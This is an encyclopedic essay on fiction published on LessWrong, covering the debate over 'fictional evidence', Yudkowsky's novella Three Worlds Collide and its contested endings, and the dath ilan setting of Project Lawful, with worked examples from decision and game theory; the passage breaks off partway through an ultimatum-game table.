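# Fiction on LessWrong: Three Worlds Collide, dath ilan and AI parables

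## Why a forum about reasoning publishes fiction

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality to which he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main contributors since November 2006. The forum covers both reasoning and AI because of Yudkowsky's own history. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he wanted to do AI safety research, made less progress than he hoped, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required, partly to find and train other people to do it. His old posts seeded the new site in February 2009 (the EA Forum, a neighbouring forum for effective altruists, dates the founding to early March), and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.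 *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a slump in 2015 and 2016, after which a new team took over the site.

The fiction is about as old as the forum. In the first week of February 2009, Yudkowsky finished posting "Three Worlds Collide", an eight-part novella about a human starship that meets two alien species. He ran it on Overcoming Bias because LessWrong was not ready yet. He introduced dath ilan, his invented civilization that coordinates better than ours, in an April Fools' Day post in 2014. Project Lawful, the very long collaborative story about a man from that world, dates from the early 2020s. Most of the short AI parables by other authors come from the late 2010s and after. The forum's best-known story is Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the essay *When can Fiction Change the World?* includes a guess that it recruited about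 half of the community.

### Values, utility and the prisoner's dilemma

Most of these stories depend on the difference between what a mind believes and what it values, meaning what it wants for its own sake. Evidence can settle a disagreement about beliefs, but it may not help resolve one about values.

Decision theorists keep the two apart with a simple formula. A utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's beliefs supply a probability p for each outcome o, given an action a. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

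EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a drug abolishes all suffering in 90% of the people who take it and does nothing to the rest. Two people accept that figure. The first rates a life without suffering at 10 and an ordinary life at 5. For her, taking the drug is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 and refusing it is worth 5, so she takes it. The second also rates an ordinary life at 5, but he thinks a life without suffering is barely a human life and rates it at 2. For him, taking the drug is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so he refuses. Another clinical trial would make the 90% figure more precise but wouldn't settle their disagreement. Their scores also have no common unit. Doubling all of hers would not change any of her choices, so adding her scores to his gives no neutral answer to what they should do together, and any compromise between minds with different values has to deal with this problem.

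Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. More data and better reasoning make a system's probabilities more accurate, but they need not bring its utility function closer to ours. This is why many characters in this fiction are clever, well informed and often polite, yet want something appalling.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of what goes wrong when two such agents meet. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

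| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way. The same reasoning holds for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Repeated play, enforceable promises, or an ability to predict one another can change the result, and much of the fiction is about finding such a solution.

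The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are utilities, so they already include any kindness one player feels towards the other. When both players are human, readers tend to forget this, feel sorry for the other prisoner and count his years in jail a second time. To prevent this, Yudkowsky replaced the other prisoner in a 2008 post with a machine that wants only paperclips, since nobody is tempted to treat extra paperclips as good in themselves. In a story, an alien species serves the same purpose and leaves more room for conversation.

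### The 2007 warning

Yudkowsky had already argued against learning from stories. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the error as drawing real-world conclusions from statements that someone invented and selected to write fiction. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published that October, gives the full argument. It reports that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

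Yudkowsky's first complaint is that storytellers choose events because they are interesting. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that hardly any film shows humankind suddenly going extinct with nothing to replace it. Such an ending may be much more likely than a heroic victory over invading robots, but it would be no fun to watch. Correcting for known distortions of this kind would still not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. A whole novel like that would be unreadable, so an author has to commit to one weapon and one sequence of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings, even with no idea what would happen.

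Finding a hypothesis worth discussing takes a lot of work. Yudkowsky calls the scenario of *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so singling out something that specific takes a hundred halvings. After 98 of them, four candidates remain, and a handful more bits would bring near-certainty. Almost all the work is therefore in narrowing the candidates to those few. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that work. The question also turns attention to armies and who will win, and away from the many possible designs for an artificial mind or how the future depends on its starting conditions.

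People can also remember fiction as if it were evidence, even when they know it is invented. Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war, so they plainly did not believe the story. Yet they cite the films as a precedent, as though the war had happened on a planet much like Earth. Yudkowsky caught himself making a similar mistake. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not raise intelligence much, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then noticed that Vinge had invented the character and chosen to make him weak.

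All of this concerns forecasts. The essay barely discusses whether a story can teach anyone what is right, and the argument over that question began sixteen months later.

### The exchange of February 2009

Robin Hanson posted the comment under the last chapter of "Three Worlds Collide". Yudkowsky's reply calls the critic only "Robin", but Pablo Stafforini's website reproduces the same words under Hanson's full name, dated 6 February 2009. Hanson (2009) complimented Yudkowsky by saying he should consider writing more fiction, but doubted that it helped anyone overcome bias. He argued that people hold inconsistent moral beliefs and dislike admitting it, so the choice and order of the dilemmas they consider can shift their beliefs, especially when the writer is good. He thought Yudkowsky had presumably chosen his dilemmas to move readers towards his own views, as every other author of moral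 fiction does, and that readers had no particular reason to think Yudkowsky's views were better. Hanson preferred to read philosophers who argue openly. An anonymous reader had a similar worry after finishing the novella, because they agreed with Yudkowsky more than before and took that as a sign of manipulation.

Yudkowsky first answered that he had published the explicit arguments before the story, and had made the case for the aliens he opposed as strong as he could. Hanson still thought readers should not relax their guard in a medium that suits sneaky persuasion just because the author has argued openly elsewhere. On 9 February, Yudkowsky (2009) gave a longer answer in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, which holds that nonfiction communicates knowledge, that fiction communicates experience, and that some experiences have no abstract equivalent. He quotes his own scene in which a teacher fires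 questions at a pupil, such as how long it takes to dodge a knife or to judge which attacker is more dangerous, and the right answer is always "less than a second". Then the teacher asks how long it takes to change one's mind when a new argument shows that a favourite theory is flawed. The pupil gives the drilled answer, the teacher roars that it is wrong, and the pupil has to stop under pressure and say that he has not finished thinking. A reader who goes along with the rhythm makes the same mistake. The scene is a good example of fiction conveying a thinking skill, but Hanson had complained about moral beliefs.

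Yudkowsky's moral example was *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel, which he called a valid argument against slavery as well as a persuasive one. He held that human morality consists partly of our capacity to hurt when we see others hurt. A novel that puts readers in the place of a mother separated from her child engages that capacity on the question of slavery, and for some people nothing else might. He added that if the slaves had had no inner experience, the book would have been a lie in a deeper sense than being fictional, and would have deceived everyone it moved.

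Readers objected to this argument on several grounds. One pointed out that neuroscientists doubted the "mirror neurons" that Yudkowsky had credited for our sympathy, and he replied that he meant the term as shorthand for whatever architecture produces empathy. Another observed that nearly everyone had accepted slavery for thousands of years, though they presumably felt sympathy too. The commenter Yvain made probably the most damaging objection, that "this policy causes suffering I can feel" does not entail "this policy is wrong". A novel about a girl who dies of a sweatshop injury would be just as moving as Stowe's, yet whether to ban sweatshops depends on what the workers would otherwise do, which is much harder to dramatise. Somebody else noted that if experience is what counts, a true story can provide it without invention.

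Yudkowsky conceded that authors can abuse fiction, and named Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, where noble heroes hold the right beliefs and contemptible villains hold the wrong ones. He also recalled an older debate about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Stuart Armstrong had argued against choosing the torture by writing a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky thought the proper counter was an equal story for every speck, and jokingly tried to post a message repeating "DUST SPECK" about a thousand times, but the mailing software stopped him. Readers sympathize with one vivid person, but their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected, so where numbers decide the matter a story will mislead unless abstract reasoning corrects it.

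He still held that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction. Anyone can write "slavery is good for the slave", but writing a believable story in which it is true takes far more work, and readers are more likely to notice where it fails. He drew on Hanson's own contrast between near and far thinking. LessWrong's *Near Far Thinking* describes the near mode as concrete, detailed and concerned with the here and now, and the far mode as abstract, schematic and given to confident predictions and polarized judgments. Yudkowsky said that stories bring us closer to the near mode, where our reactions are harder to twist.

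Hanson thought this got fiction backwards. In *Beware Detached Detail*, he argues that near thoughts are more honest because they guide real choices, where mistakes have consequences. Fictional detail feels near but guides no real choices. Viewers of a film can feel sure, without risking anything, that they would have freed slaves, while films about helping one's poor neighbours are rare. He contrasts looking both ways at a real street corner with imagining a ten-foot devil who tempts you in a desert, which may be more vivid but which no one has ever had to act on.

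So far this is a disagreement about psychology that an experiment might settle, though both men argued from examples. Hanson's other point does not depend on the psychology. In the comments he restated it by asking whether a typical reader could trust Yudkowsky's good faith, whatever Yudkowsky himself knew about it, given how much propaganda there is in similar stories by other people. The next day Yudkowsky followed up with "Informers and Persuaders", which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Informers and Persuaders* summarises as a hypothetical about a world where some authors want to win readers to a theory and others only want to share valuable information. Readers in that world cannot tell from outside which authors are honest. Open argument does not make authors more honest, but it does let a stranger check the steps, so Hanson seems to have had the stronger case on this narrower point.

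### Three jobs for a story

The philosopher Currie (1996), in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, starts from the fact that most fiction is false and its readers generally know it, so they cannot learn from it by believing what they read. What they might be doing instead depends on the story's purpose.

A story can illustrate an argument that its author has made elsewhere, which was Yudkowsky's first defence of the novella. Only the argument then supports the conclusion, and the 2007 warning applies only if readers treat the story as further evidence and become surer that alien values could be horrible because they have now "met" some.

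A story can also serve as a thought experiment in which readers judge what the characters should do in a given situation. The warning doesn't apply to that verdict, since nobody claims the situation is likely and readers judge for themselves, but it does apply to any factual assumption that slips in with the set-up. One commenter objected that the aliens in the novella offer to remove human suffering as if they could do so without changing the rest of the brain, which he thought impossible. Hanson's worry about the choice and order of dilemmas fully applies here.

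*Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, defends something close to this use. The insight it describes is often a hypothesis that a person had never considered but that deserves a non-negligible probability before any evidence comes in. Such insights are useful to people because, unlike an ideal reasoner, they don't see every consequence of what they know. This conflicts with the 2007 essay less than it may seem to, since a story can suggest a hypothesis without showing that it is likely. One commenter objected that in a sane world people would find such hypotheses by asking directly what could happen, which he saw as the difference between the Terminator and the paperclip maximizer.

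The warning applies most strongly to persuasion by feeling, as Yudkowsky effectively concedes in his condition on *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. The reader's grief is real, and she can learn something about her own values from it. But it bears on the world only if real people suffer in that way, and Stowe's readers had to learn that from a source other than her plot.

Yudkowsky ended with more doubt than his title suggests, writing that he had always been of two minds about publishing longer fiction about the future. Even honest fiction can get past a reader's critical faculties, he argued, and telling people about the fallacy does not prevent it. He saw no problem with using fiction for shorter philosophical points. By that standard, the parables are the safest of the three bodies of work and Project Lawful is by far the riskiest. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, one reader thought Yudkowsky's stories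 escape the danger because they are too obviously ridiculous to be mistaken for evidence. Another doubted this, saying he believes moderately absurd fiction about as readily as anything else if the interactions between the characters work.

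## Three Worlds Collide: three species with incompatible values

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics and rational conduct, according to its index page. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Naturalists answer these questions without appealing to God or to moral facts built into the universe. In Yudkowsky's version, "right" refers to a standard that humans happen to have. A mind with a different make-up would have a different standard and would be asking a different question when it decided what to do.

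He adds that the story was both widely popular and widely criticized. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts reviewed it under the title "In Praise of Baby-Eating" and compared it to a 1950s first-contact story as Jonathan Swift might have written it if he had known game theory.

A human ship investigates an exploded star and finds an alien ship already there. Ships travel through "starlines", wormholes that link one star to another. The explosion lit up every starline leading to that system, so a third species soon arrives too. Akon, the ship's administrator, has to decide what to do. He is advised by the Confessor, a hooded officer who guards the crew's sanity, carries a stun weapon for anyone who loses it, and has sworn never to take command.

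### How infanticide became good

In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the crew's expert on alien minds works out how the Babyeaters evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as fish do, and began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in one pen and could not feed them all. A parent gained by adding children to the pen, because more of the survivors would be its own, but the tribe raised stronger adults if it thinned the pen out. Evolution normally favours the selfish parent, but here it did not, because the tribe treated anyone who hid a child, or went easy on their own, as a traitor. The Babyeaters evolved emotions for enforcing this rule, which later gave rise to honour, friendship and loyalty. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and their word for "wrong" shares a symbol with "mercy".

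The adults love their children and believe this makes the sacrifice noble. The children can talk, and they run away and protest. Their crystal brains take about a month to die inside the parent. The adults eat about ten times their own number of children every year. From these figures, one reader calculated that there are about 0.83 dying children for every living adult (10 × 1/12), so nearly half the species is dying in pain at any moment.

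When the Babyeaters learn that humans don't eat their children, they hold their fire and write a long, careful argument for the practice. They claim to argue from universal principles. Every species wants to survive, they say, and when parents have many offspring and eat nearly all of them, the stronger selection makes their species evolve faster and survive longer. The human pilot asks whether they have ever tried breeding thousands of children instead of hundreds. They never have, though they easily could and would have done so long ago if they really cared about the speed of evolution. Another officer points out that humans already select among millions of sperm, which doesn't require eating children. The Babyeaters were eating children millions of years before they had heard of evolution, and only later used it to justify the practice.

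Akon then admits that he had thought of writing the Babyeaters a similar letter to persuade them to stop. It would have failed in the same way. The Confessor later tells him that neither alien species is evidence that humanity has gone wrong, because they are not asking the question humans ask. This summarizes Yudkowsky's metaethics, though the plot doesn't establish it. The pilot's question shows that the Babyeaters' stated reason isn't their real one. A philosopher who believes in universal moral truths could agree and say that the Babyeaters have missed those truths.

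### The Superhappies use the same argument on humans

The Superhappies store genes and thoughts in a single chemical system, so sex passes on feelings and perhaps knowledge as well as genes. They feel whatever others feel. Once they had the technology, they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. News of the Babyeater children incapacitates most of their crew, and command passes to the Lady 3rd, one of three officers who can suppress their emotions in a crisis.

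She asks humanity to abolish its suffering too. Akon replies that her people must think some pain is worth having, because they keep their sympathy even though it hurts them. She says they never valued the pain. A general capacity to share feelings was the simplest kind of sympathy, and they hadn't expected to meet star-travelling species that still suffered. If they ever meet one they cannot repair, they will edit the pain out of their sympathy and keep the urge to help. One reader thought Akon should have borrowed this answer and said that humans don't value pain for itself either, but that it is bound up with things they do value and they don't know how to remove it cleanly.

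Akon says instead that humans chose to keep their suffering. She answers that their children did not, because a child in pain has no theory about what pain is for and only wants it to stop. The human crew had just said much the same about the Babyeater young, who have not yet acquired the adults' values. Her argument is clever because any reader who wanted to rescue those children has already accepted most of it.

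Resistance looks hopeless. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans. The Superhappies' ship is growing by 2% an hour, fast enough to divide in two every 35 hours.

### The merger

The Lady 3rd proposes combining the three species' utility functions until all three "satisfice", meaning each reaches a level it finds good enough. Each species would receive compensation for the changes the others demand.

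| | What it must change | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eat only children who are not yet conscious; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | The other two species also start bearing extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious |
| **Humans** | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; eat infants who are not yet conscious | Superhappies who make art humans like and have a sense of humour; a new experience meant to deepen love; probably advanced technology |
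| **Superhappies** | Come to want more complex pleasures, provided the total does not fall much; eat infants who are not yet conscious | An end to the suffering they share; sex with humans, by mechanical means |

The Babyeater children would still flee, scream and voice simple objections, but nobody would be there to suffer.

Satisficing gets round the difficulty that different minds' utilities have no common unit. Nobody has to add Babyeater honour to human happiness. An outcome x only has to clear a minimum for each species by that species' own measure:

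U_B(x) ≥ b, U_H(x) ≥ h, U_S(x) ≥ s

But the plan also changes the three utility functions. The Babyeaters refuse it based on their current values, as the Lady 3rd predicted, and she destroys their ship and prepares to impose the change by force. They will be content once their values are edited, but a thorough enough edit would make them content with almost anything. The formula gives a fair bargain only if it uses the utility functions the parties have when they start negotiating.

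Akon still finds the offer remarkably decent, and it is decent compared with the human crew's best plan for the Babyeaters, which was to alter the children and sterilize or imprison the adults without compensation.

Readers were less impressed. One argued that fair negotiators would have raised their offer until the Babyeaters accepted and bargained from there. (Yudkowsky's later fiction about dath ilan covers how to divide the gains from a bargain in much more detail.) Others thought alien jokes and art were worth almost nothing compared with a species' identity. Somebody pointed out that humans don't need the Superhappies to change at all, and could have waived the compensation in return for a smaller edit to themselves. A particularly good suggestion was to switch pain off by default and let people turn it back on, which would protect children without deciding for adults. There was also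 a worry that a civilization that compromises with every species it meets will eventually lose its original values.

### Two endings

Akon says yes in both endings. By then the ship's engineer has learned from the Babyeaters' data that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star, which also closes the star's starlines. Human physicists had known this and hidden it by giving a false value for a physical constant.

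In *Normal Ending*, posted on 4 February, Yudkowsky (2009) has the agreement go ahead. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they hear the terms. On Earth, many parents kill their children and themselves, and the government hides the bodies from the Superhappies. The ships that arrive are beautiful to all three species. Akon steps into a capsule, and as it rises towards one of them he pinches himself hard and weeps for the last time. The chapter ends with the words "And he lived happily ever after."

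In the "True Ending", the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but he could not let Akon keep his word. He breaks his oath by taking command, and the ship hurries back to Huygens, the colony system between the aliens and Earth. The crew announce the coming disaster on the public prediction markets by betting nearly everything they own that everyone left in the system will be dead within about four hours. That isn't enough time to evacuate a tenth of the planet's children. When the planet's president demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, her own Confessor stuns her. Fifteen billion people die, including the crew.

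The crew had a cheaper way to keep humanity as it was. They could have blown up the star where the three ships met.

| Choice | Who dies | Humans altered? | Babyeater children saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the star at the meeting place | The crew | No | No |
| Accept the merger | Suicides and the children they take with them | Yes | Yes |
| Destroy Huygens | Fifteen billion people | No | Yes |

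Destroying Huygens leaves the route from the Superhappies to the Babyeaters open, so compared with the first choice, the fifteen billion die for the sake of the Babyeater children. Much of the later argument about whether alteration is worse than fifteen billion deaths leaves this out.

Readers' comments determined which of the story's two endings was "true". The fifth chapter stopped with the Confessor's arm in mid-swing. Yudkowsky announced that in one ending the Confessor stuns the pilot, who is lunging forward in a rage, and kept the other ending secret. He would post both, but the secret ending would count as what really happened only if somebody proposed it in the comments before the first ending went up the next day. He took the labels "normal" and "true" from visual novels, a kind of interactive story in which a plot often has an ending of each type.

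Readers suggested stunning everyone, blackmailing the Superhappies with the bomb, and destroying Earth's sun to scatter humanity. One reader worked out the Huygens solution and explained why it would still let the Superhappies reach the Babyeaters. That reader assumed Huygens was sparsely populated, quick to evacuate or expendable, and still wasn't sure about choosing it. The "True" in the title therefore means that somebody solved a puzzle, not that the readers approved.

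### Many readers preferred the merger

According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions to the novella is surprise that the "Normal Ending" is not meant to be the better one. In the comments on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, Yudkowsky's defence of fiction as moral argument, one reader said the story had pushed them towards the Superhappies and that they couldn't see what was so valuable about pain.

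Another commenter granted that Yudkowsky had made the Superhappies' argument as strong as he could, but thought he had not done the same for their ending. The supernova version got two chapters, with market manipulation and new sides to the characters, while the merger got one gloomy chapter in which everybody dreads the future. When readers revisited Yudkowsky's chapter in 2013, one complained that the crew's star-destroying weapon never goes off in it and that the prediction markets vanish. The same reader thought experts in happiness would have known to leave people a way out, since even an unused option can prevent desperate acts.

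A commenter called Tyrrell had a more basic objection. Readers are apparently supposed to conclude that the merger is bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people, but not bad enough to justify destroying Earth and scattering the colonies. Tyrrell saw nothing in the story, or in the philosophical posts before it, to support that ranking. Tyrrell also thought the ending could backfire, because someone who finds the destruction of Huygens monstrous may take it as proof that the reasoning Yudkowsky teaches leads to monstrous conclusions.

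HughRistik, another commenter, agreed that alteration didn't seem terrible enough as written, but argued that it would go much further than removing suffering. If the Superhappies removed suffering from a human brain, they would upset everything connected to it and probably drive the person mad, though happily so. They would then need more edits to restore sanity. With no model of a sane human who cannot suffer, they would have to guess, and they would tend to make the person more like themselves. People without shame or guilt would also lose some of their restraint, so the Superhappies would have to remove aggression next. Each repair would require another, until the result was close to a Superhappy with a few human touches. HughRistik thought more of humanity might survive if humans did the editing themselves.

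If that's right, the table above understates what humans give up. But this is a factual claim about brains, and Yudkowsky left it out of the plot. The Superhappies run a ship with three officers and can redesign a whole species' life cycle, so a reader may fairly assume that they could remove pain without wrecking the rest. HughRistik recommended a longer Normal Ending that showed the damage. That would have made the moral clearer, but only by inventing evidence for it.

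Yudkowsky's comments address this only indirectly. He described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He noted that some readers had come to agree with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. He evidently saw this agreement as a danger, but his comments give readers who already share the Superhappies' view no reason to abandon it.

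The last chapter also contains more doubt than the critics acknowledge. While the crew wait for the blast, the Confessor compares them to the airmen who bombed Hiroshima. He says that killing by pressing a button is easy for people who believe they are right, whether or not they are.

### The future that legalized rape

Halfway through the story, Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity took a wrong turn. The Confessor is more than five hundred years old, one of the few people left who were born on Earth before star travel. He mentions that non-consensual sex used to be illegal. Akon finds this quaint. He imagines how dull flirting must have been when a man knew that the woman couldn't "take matters into her own hands", and he can't think what harm the legal kind could do. The Confessor says that his generation nearly overthrew the government over its legalization. In the final chapter, he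 reveals that he committed a rape and murder in his youth.

The scene puts readers in the position of ancestors who see that a happy, peaceful human society has dropped a value they consider beyond question. One commenter explained that the detail is supposed to be abhorrent, for the same reason that letting the Superhappies edit human values would be.

It took over the discussion of that chapter. Yudkowsky said he had pictured a society that had moved the boundaries of consent, not abolished them. "No" would still mean no in some matters, and kissing someone against their will might be a serious violation, though closer to posting a naked photograph of them online than to rape as we know it. One woman objected that he had casually used a loaded word for something men use to torture and dominate women, and had explained it only in the comments, where most readers would never see it. Another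 reader said the example was bound to make many women uncomfortable, and that men who write such thought experiments rarely choose examples that would make themselves uncomfortable.

The explanation also weakens the example. If people in that future feel little violation and face no violence, perhaps they still value what we value and only their circumstances have changed. If the violation is as bad as it is now, Akon's society is tolerating a great wrong. Yudkowsky needs a case where the act is still what we condemn but people have sincerely stopped minding it, and he can't establish that in a few lines of banter.

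The scene exposes a tension between two of the Confessor's decisions. He accepted a change that horrified him because his descendants had made it themselves, and he says that people as old as he is must not steer humanity. A few hours later he destroys a solar system to stop aliens from making a different change. Readers who accept both decisions have to care about who changes human values as well as what the values become.

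### Would humans agree with one another?

*The Baby-Eating Aliens* opens by calling the story an "impossible outcome", a future in which AI never worked. The aliens therefore stand in for minds with other values, and their intelligence does not lead them to adopt the human view. The Babyeaters discovered probability theory and have lived in peace since their last war, in which the users of science killed everybody else. Akon complains that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness, and that this only lets them be horrible by each other's standards.

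This is a rather gentle picture of AI. Both alien species evolved in societies, and both act in good faith by their own standards. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to offer anyone compensation. Nobody built the aliens either, so the story offers no lessons on how to give a machine the values its makers intend. One reader did connect the plot to AI, reasoning that if physicists had hidden how to make stars explode, the crew should search their archives for promising AI projects that had mysteriously stopped.

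The novella mostly treats "human values" as one thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in a series of essays on AI and the control of the future. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong utility function will tend to produce a worthless or horrible world. Two standards can agree about ordinary cases and still favor very different things at the extreme. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest player is seldom the best. If this makes a slightly misaligned AI dangerous, the same reasoning should apply to other people, since their values also differ slightly from one's own. A commenter on the essay imagined Alice as dictator of the universe, filling the galaxies with whatever she values most after full reflection. Bob might be about as unhappy with the result as if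 she had chosen paperclips.

The title builds on what Carlsmith calls deep atheism. *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) describes this as a fundamental distrust of the universe, based on the view that reality is hostile or indifferent to human flourishing. An earlier essay in the series connects the Babyeaters with an experiment that Yudkowsky likes to cite against biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding. Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, and by Yudkowsky's account the adults began eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that he doesn't see this result in the cited paper.

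The comments under the novella are some evidence for his worry. A fairly uniform group of readers, given the same facts, disagreed completely about which ending was the catastrophe. But the comments were quick reactions, and part of the disagreement was factual, since readers who disagreed about whether pain could be removed cleanly were judging different offers. Settling that question might lead many of them to agree, but it probably wouldn't change the mind of the reader who saw nothing valuable in pain.

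The plot depends on the same question. When Akon warns that he can't speak for all humankind, the Lady 3rd replies that he is not an exceptional decision-maker, so his choice strongly indicates what others would choose. She leaves with his promise, but in the True Ending the ship's Confessor, standing behind Akon, has already decided otherwise.

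## Dath ilan and Project Lawful: teaching through an invented civilization

On 1 April 2014, Yudkowsky "confessed" to being an ordinary man from a parallel Earth called dath ilan who had taken all his ideas from its standard schooling. He answered readers' questions about it in a later April Fools' post. He then moved it into glowfic, fiction that two or more authors write in alternating forum posts, each voicing different characters. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* describes the original dath ilan as a setting where people have solved all their coordination problems, and the current version as Yudkowsky's "medianverse", a world whose average inhabitant resembles him.

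The 2014 post uses cars to show what a coordination problem is. In the adaptation that appears as Secular Solstice's *Dath Ilan*, electric cars need autopilots, autopilots need closed and predictable tunnels, and tunnels need electric cars, because petrol fumes would choke everyone inside. Nobody gains by switching alone, so Earth keeps its petrol cars and open roads. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Dath ilani children learn the concept at nine, along with a duty to do their part in getting out of bad ones.

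### How dath ilan works

Dath ilan has a billion people, one world government and technology about as advanced as ours. Schools teach everyone economics, probability and decision theory. Yudkowsky and Ravid's *Dath Ilan* describes a society that taxes land, status goods and marketing but not income, and cryonically preserves everyone who dies. A murderer who doesn't want to destroy his victim permanently can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, who freeze the head and have sworn not to report him.

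Dath ilan's voters choose their government indirectly, through people they can talk to. Each voter lends a vote to a Delegate, Delegates back Electors, Electors back Representatives, and Representatives elect nine Legislators. A Delegate needs at least 50 votes, and votes beyond 200 add less and less influence. Every regulation lapses unless a serving Legislator has read it aloud and accepted the blame for it. Citizens rehearse a revolt each year at the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival. Including such rehearsals, dath ilan spends more on being able to defeat its own army than on the army itself.

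People in dath ilan consult prediction markets for many decisions, with traders betting on what will happen. If a ticket that pays 1 when an event occurs sells for 0.97, the price implies a 97% chance of the event. The Keepers, an order with much harsher training in reasoning, also trade in these markets. They look after knowledge that others might be better off without. The dath ilani who first thought of nuclear weapons told the Keepers before she told the government. When Keepers bet against a policy, they often give no reason, and the policy usually doesn't go ahead.

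Dath ilan's strangest institution is the concealment of its own past. It has hidden its old books and mothballed its old cities, for reasons that few living people know. Yudkowsky and Ravid point out that, in the fiction, this means a dath ilani who lands in a badly run society has hardly any idea what one looks like and has to work it out.

### Keltham in Cheliax

TV Tropes credits Project Lawful, also called Planecrash, mainly to Yudkowsky (writing as Iarwain) and lintamande, with smaller parts by others. It was under way by April 2022, passed a million words that year and eventually reached about 1.8 million.

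Keltham, a young man from dath ilan with ambitions as an investor, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a poor medieval country in Golarion, the world of the Pathfinder role-playing game. Its rulers serve Asmodeus, the god of Hell. A military wizard called Carissa Sevar reports Keltham to her government, which decides to extract as much of his science as it can before he learns what Hell is, and hopes to make him evil in the meantime. In an early scene, Carissa suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan, so that he can collect the souls of its dead instead of letting them cease to exist. Keltham is thrilled, because dath ilan freezes its dead in the hope of saving them.

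He sets out to start an industrial revolution and begins by lecturing on logic, then probability, utility and coordination. He justifies the rules of probability with Dutch book arguments. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of a dry day. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be offered bets like these, which seem fair to them but together guarantee a loss.

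The plot then applies the lectures to Keltham's own situation. While he teaches his students how to weigh evidence, they control which evidence reaches him. He keeps estimating the odds that he is the target of a conspiracy, but a friendly, well-rehearsed Cheliax looks much like an honest one, and an observation that is equally likely either way should not change his estimate. Looking harder could also mislead him. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* includes a fan-made contents table in which a chapter called "Going Meta" ends with the warning that anyone who hunts for enough tiny signs will eventually find some.

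A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* (2022) thought the lessons are hard to shorten because, although the explicit teaching is compact, characters practise it just before or after. The same commenter compared the format to a role-playing game, in which one author's character tries a door and the other author says whether it opens. This partly answers Yudkowsky's own complaint that storytellers choose what happens, since he can't simply decree that Keltham's plans succeed. The answer is limited, though, because the outcomes still come from two friendly collaborators rather than from reality.

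### Twelve chips

The lesson readers have taken up most is about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. In Project Lawful, dath ilani children play for twelve jellychips, and six each is fair.

A child could refuse every offer below six. Proposers who knew this would have no reason to offer less, but any honest disagreement about what was fair would cost both children everything. The older children therefore teach a softer rule. When the proposer wants to keep 7 and offers 5, accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects

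7 × (slightly less than 6/7) = slightly less than 6

and would have done at least as well by offering an even split. If the proposer tries to keep 8, accept with a probability a bit further below 6/8.

*Ultimatum Game*, a nonfiction account of the same rule, makes "slightly below" exact by raising the fraction to the power 1.01. For twelve chips, the results are:

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
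|---|---|---|---|---|
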